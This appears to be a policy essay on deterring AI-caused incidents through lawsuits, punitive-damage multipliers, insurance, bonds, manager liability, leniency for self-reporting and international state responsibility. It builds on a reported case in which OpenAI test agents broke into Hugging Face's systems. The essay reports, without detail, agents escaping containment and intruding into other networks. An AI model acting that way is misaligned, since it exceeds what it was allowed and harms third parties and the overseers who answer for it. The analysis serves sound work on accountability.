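A government can punish a company whatever the victim wants. Hugging Face reported the July intrusion to law enforcement but then took no legal action. Even so, Slabe notes that 15 states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI, and that Alabama issued a subpoena on 24 August under its consumer-protection laws. LASST's lawsuit followed in September, and Hugging Face is not a party to it. According to a CNBC report cited by Constantin, the lawsuit appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm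 by its rogue systems.

Public enforcers can also make more believable threats. Dulles's threat of massive retaliation was hard to believe because carrying it out would have destroyed the United States. An attorney general who sues a software company risks losing the case, but not a counterattack. A wrongly accused company can defend itself in court, so a mistake is much less likely to lead to escalation.

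Private retaliation is mostly illegal. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes an exception for authorised police and intelligence work, but none for a victim that breaks into its attacker's computers. Members of Congress introduced bills in 2017 and 2019 that would have allowed some hacking back, but neither passed. The ban is sensible when a victim can't reliably identify its attacker. If Hugging Face had hacked back, it would probably have hit Modal's customer. A company may still block traffic, close accounts, end a contract or sue.

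This difference from states disappears when the attacker is out of reach. Taiwan cannot easily arrest hackers in China, so after the July intrusion into its government systems, it was in much the same position as a state facing another state.

### Why Hugging Face did not sue

In a CNN interview on 31 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the intrusion a crime but said he did not want to sue. Novak (2026) quotes his reasons in *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*. Hugging Face had about 200 people and lacked the legal resources, or the will, to spend its time on a lawsuit, and he thought AI needed collaboration more than confrontation.

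Hugging Face's CEO asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to help Hugging Face's community build cyber defences. He also wanted the complete records of what the agents had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). A court would probably have awarded far less than $100 million, and a trial would have drawn attention to Hugging Face's own security weaknesses.

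OpenAI also helped Hugging Face analyse the attack and admitted the company to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work. This access was useful to Hugging Face because commercial models had refused its requests for help during the attack. OpenAI was also a customer. As Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) observes, Hugging Face's value depends on serving companies in different parts of the market, and a long lawsuit against one of the largest could have made that harder.

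It is unclear how much of this Hugging Face received. OpenAI committed $1 billion to cyber defence on 3 September, but *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a programme that starts with operators of essential services in the United States. Slabe points out that a company that does not sue may still have recovered its losses privately, and that outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

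Allied states behave similarly. When Israeli forces attacked the American ship USS Liberty in 1967, killing 34 people, Israel called it a mistake, apologised and paid compensation, and the alliance survived. But deterrence theorists usually have rivals in mind, whereas victims of AI-caused incidents will often be the responsible company's customers, suppliers or investors.

A company harmed in an incident can also be sold. Delangue cited the intrusion when asked what had led Hugging Face to consider a sale, according to Asianet Newsable's *The OpenAI Agent Breach That Led To Nvidia's $13B Hugging Face Deal*. The companies expect Nvidia's purchase to close in the first half of 2027. A victim has two years to bring a federal computer-crime claim, so for about a year Nvidia could decide whether Hugging Face sues. Nvidia has even less reason to sue because it sells chips to OpenAI and has invested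 in it.

Hugging Face could have committed itself to a response in advance by requiring every customer to agree to pay a fixed sum if the customer's agents broke into its systems. But American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term that sets a penalty far above the likely loss. A private agreement can therefore make compensation more certain, but it cannot add much punishment.

### Damages when most wrongdoers escape

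A company may escape liability because nobody identifies it or the victim prefers not to sue. Suppose investigators identify the source of half of all break-ins, and half of those victims sue and win. The company then pays one time in four. If a break-in does $10 million of harm and the court awards $10 million, the company's expected liability is $2.5 million, so it will not buy a $7 million precaution that would prevent the break-in.

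If the chance of punishment is one in four, the court has to award $40 million for expected liability to equal the $10 million harm. The company then saves $3 million on average by buying the precaution. *Deterrence and Damages* calls this the multiplier principle, under which the penalty should equal the harm divided by the probability of punishment.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, conclude that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. Calandrillo (2012) accepts that a defendant may therefore owe them without having done anything morally reprehensible. He also warns that huge awards for merely offensive behaviour can deter too much and raise prices.

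On this view, a break-in that the victim never noticed calls for a larger multiplier than an obvious one, even if the developer was equally careless both times. But nobody knows how many such cases stay hidden. If companies pay one time in ten instead of one in four, the correct award is $100 million, and a court has no reliable way to tell which rate is right.

### Companies that cannot pay

Now suppose the company has only $20 million. The court can still award $40 million, but the company can pay at most $20 million, so its expected liability is at most a quarter of that, or $5 million. It will again skip the $7 million precaution, even if the court raises the award to $400 million. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls parties that cannot fully pay what they legally owe "judgment proof".

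Multiplied damages can fully deter a company only if its assets are at least equal to the harm divided by the chance that it is held liable. For a company with $20 million in assets that could cause $10 million in harm, that chance must be at least one in two. Better investigation raises the chance of liability, so it can deter a small company when larger awards cannot.

A leading developer could easily pay $40 million, but the company that runs the booking agent probably could not. In a large enough catastrophe, no developer could pay the full damages. Companies can also limit what they can lose, for example by putting risky work into a subsidiary with few assets. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found evidence in 1990 that fear of liability had led American businesses to do this with hazardous work. Courts occasionally make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts, but usually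 only if the parent abused the arrangement.

States rarely escape their obligations by disappearing. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took over its seat on the UN Security Council and most of its foreign debt. But when a company goes bankrupt, the people it harmed have to share whatever remains with its other creditors. If a company sells its assets before it closes, the buyer usually does not take on its liabilities, though a buyer of the whole company would.

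Moving abroad gives a large developer only limited protection, because courts can still reach its sales and property in the countries it leaves. A small operator that rents all its servers can close and reopen elsewhere under a new name. A year-long ban would have little effect on such an operator unless the ban also applied to its owners.

### Insurance and bonds

One remedy is to let a company run risky systems only if it can pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that such rules can improve decisions about whether to start a risky activity and how carefully to carry it out. But a minimum asset requirement may exclude small companies whose work is worth the risk. Suppose a start-up's agents produce $3 million of benefit a year and $1 million of expected harm. A rule requiring $40 million in assets would close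 it, and society would lose a net benefit of $2 million a year.

Compulsory insurance lets the start-up continue, but its effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can check the company's precautions. In the earlier example, full cover for a $40 million award costs the insurer $10 million on average if the company skips the precaution. An insurer that can check will charge about $10 million without the precaution and almost nothing with it, so the company spends $7 million on the precaution to save $10 million. An insurer that can't check has to charge the same either way, so the company gains nothing from being careful. Without insurance, it at least risked $5 million of its own money. Shavell finds more generally that insurance requirements tend to strengthen the incentive to take care when insurers can observe that care, and to weaken the incentive when they can't.

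AI insurers would therefore need something like inspectors inside the laboratories, because the precautions that mattered in July, such as monitoring test runs, could not be seen from outside. California also forbids insurance against punitive damages. If the court awarded $10 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages, the insurer would pay the compensation, but the company would have only $20 million to pay the punitive damages. The total expected payment would be $7.5 million, less than the $10 million of harm.

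A bond works even if the company has no money, because someone else already holds the deposit when the incident happens. However, the company cannot use that money for anything else, so a large bond excludes small companies just as an asset requirement does. Governments then come under pressure to accept promises instead. American coal companies have to guarantee that they will restore the land they mine, and several states let large companies back this guarantee with their own financial strength instead of a deposit. Three of the largest coal companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016, when the guarantees were most needed. AI companies with high valuations and little cash could ask for the same exception.

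### Managers who take the risk

Suppose a manager has to decide whether to stop a test. Stopping would delay a launch and cost the company $300,000. Continuing carries a 5% chance of an incident that would cost the company $10 million, an expected cost of $500,000, so the company would be better off if she stopped the test. But she would lose a $100,000 bonus if the launch were delayed, and a job worth $1 million to her if the incident happened. Her expected loss from continuing is only $50,000, so she lets the test run.

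A larger fine on the company does not change a manager's incentives unless the company passes it on, for example by withholding bonuses after an incident. Political leaders have similar conflicts of interest, because a leader who orders an attack seldom suffers the consequences personally. However, a court can usually hold a manager accountable much more easily than it can a foreign head of government.

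In other industries, American law already allows senior officers to be convicted for breaches by their staff. Slabe cites Supreme Court decisions from 1943 and 1975 that upheld such convictions. The officers need not have taken part in the breach or known about it, but they had a defence if they could show they had been powerless to prevent it. In Australia, Slabe led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences that expose officers to up to 25 years in prison if negligence causes a worker's death.

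Personal liability could drive good people away from safety jobs and encourage managers to avoid learning about problems. Companies can often reimburse a manager for damages or insure her against them, though she would still have to serve any prison sentence herself. Prosecutors may also charge whoever was closest to the incident, as in the Arizona crash. Liability would have to fall on someone with the power to stop the test, and it would have to cover warnings she should have received as well as those she read.

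### Rewarding companies that report themselves

Heavy penalties discourage disclosure if they apply equally to companies that come forward. Suppose a developer finds a $10 million break-in in its old logs that nobody else has noticed. If it says nothing, it has a one-in-four chance of owing $40 million, or $10 million on average. If it reports the break-in and still owes $40 million, it pays $30 million more than it would on average by staying silent.

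The solution is to apply the multiplier only to companies that stay silent. A developer that reports itself would owe ordinary damages of $10 million, which is what silence would cost it on average, so a small discount would make reporting cheaper. The developer would have almost as much reason to prevent break-ins as before, and the victim would be paid and could repair the flaw. Leniency of this kind is well established in the economics of law enforcement, and *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) includes self-reporting among its main topics.

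This works less well for a developer with only $20 million. Staying silent costs it $5 million on average, so it will report only if reporting costs less. The victim would then recover less than half its loss, and a compensation fund could pay the rest.

Leniency also does little to make companies look for incidents. A developer that never reads its logs has roughly the same expected liability as one that finds and reports a break-in, and it saves the cost of searching. Anthropic searched its old test runs voluntarily. A regulator that wanted other companies to do the same would have to require such searches or offer more leniency.

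Existing leniency schemes fit AI-caused incidents only partly. The US Justice Department does not prosecute the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess, which works because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that holds the only records of an incident has less reason to fear this, though an employee or testing partner might report it. American pilots who unintentionally break a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it to NASA within ten days, but this protection does not cover accidents. A similar rule would suit containment failures that harm nobody, such as the one OpenAI found on 5 July.

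In CBS News' *Hugging Face CEO Clément Delangue on "Face the Nation with Margaret Brennan"* (2026), Delangue calls for companies to be required to disclose their agents' cyberattacks and the record of each agent's instructions and steps, so that others can see whether a person, the system or the AI made the mistake. Those records would be the best evidence against the developer in court, so the penalty for hiding them needs to be larger than the liability they might reveal.

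### When a state answers for a company

If a private American laboratory's agents break into a Chinese electricity company, China may want to act against the United States. Whether it lawfully can depends mainly on the Articles on State Responsibility, which the United Nations' International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments accept most of them as a statement of existing law. A company's conduct counts as the state's own if:

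- the law gives the company governmental powers and it was using them
- the company acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control
- the state later acknowledges and adopts the conduct as its own

It is hard to prove that a government controls another group's actions. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that American money, weapons and training for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua were not enough to make the United States responsible for the rebels' abuses. The United States would have needed effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, a government does not become responsible for a break-in by a laboratory simply because it buys the laboratory's models or helps pay for its data centres, but it would be responsible if it had ordered the break-in.

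The difficult case is when a government hires a laboratory to test agents on the government's own networks and the agents enter a foreign network. Under the Commission's commentary, the government's responsibility depends on whether the agents' conduct was incidental to the assigned mission or clearly went beyond it. This test resembles Weil's distinction between the two bouncers.

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to act. In 1949 the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. Nobody proved that Albania had laid the mines, but the court concluded that it must have known about them and had given no warning. Lawyers call this a failure of due diligence. The state answers for failing to act on what it knew, not for the private act itself. Governments disagree about whether this duty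 binds them in cyberspace.

If it does, a message through the planned US–China incident channel could have legal consequences. The American government might not know about the intrusion until China sent it the details, and doing nothing after that could itself be a breach.

These findings determine whether China may take countermeasures. A countermeasure is a normally illegal act, such as disrupting another government's computers, that a victim state may use to make the responsible state stop or repair a wrong. It must not involve force and must be proportionate to the injury, which rules out anything like the damages multiplier. The victim must normally first demand that the other state stop. If the victim takes countermeasures against the wrong state, it has itself broken the law. An automatic countermeasure would therefore be legally as well as politically dangerous. The sabotage that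 *Superintelligence Strategy* describes would be hard to justify as a countermeasure, because building a powerful AI model is not in itself an international wrong.

China could still ban the laboratory's products, prosecute the company or expel diplomats without first proving that the American government was responsible. In a grave and imminent emergency, it might also disable the servers behind the attack, whoever owned them, and plead necessity.

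### Problems that companies and states share

Rival companies, like rival states, fear slowing down alone, but they face different obstacles to slowing down together. States can sign a treaty, but nobody can enforce it. Companies could enforce a contract in court, but agreeing to slow down may break antitrust law. A limit imposed by law would avoid the antitrust problem, but it would not bind a competitor in another country.

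Promises by both companies and states are also open to doubt. Courts don't force states to carry out their threats, and none forced Anthropic to keep its pledge to pause. A company can make a firmer commitment than a state by putting the promise in a contract with someone willing to sue, but the published safety frameworks are not such contracts.

Companies can also misread an attack as badly as states do. Delangue told CBS News that people at Hugging Face associated cyberattacks with nation states and hacker groups, not a prominent American company. Such expectations are reasonable when accidents are rare, but they become misleading as more companies test agents that can escape.

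The comparison is closest for developers that a government cannot easily do without. Novak wrote in July that there was no sign of a criminal investigation into OpenAI, and that a teenager without its political connections would probably have been treated very differently. A government that uses a developer's models for defence, or to protect power stations and hospitals, would hurt itself by closing that developer, so a threat to do so has the same weakness as a threat of massive retaliation.

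Large banks have benefited from similar doubts. HSBC admitted in 2012 that it had failed to stop Mexican drug cartels from laundering money through it, and paid about $1.9 billion to avoid prosecution. The next year the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had become so large that they were hard to prosecute. But in 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences and stayed open. It paid about $3 billion, and a regulator capped the size of its American business. A comparable penalty for an AI developer would be a cap on the computing power it may use for training, or a ban on one kind of test until it passed an inspection. Either would do the government less harm than closing the developer, so the developer would have more reason to believe the government would impose it.
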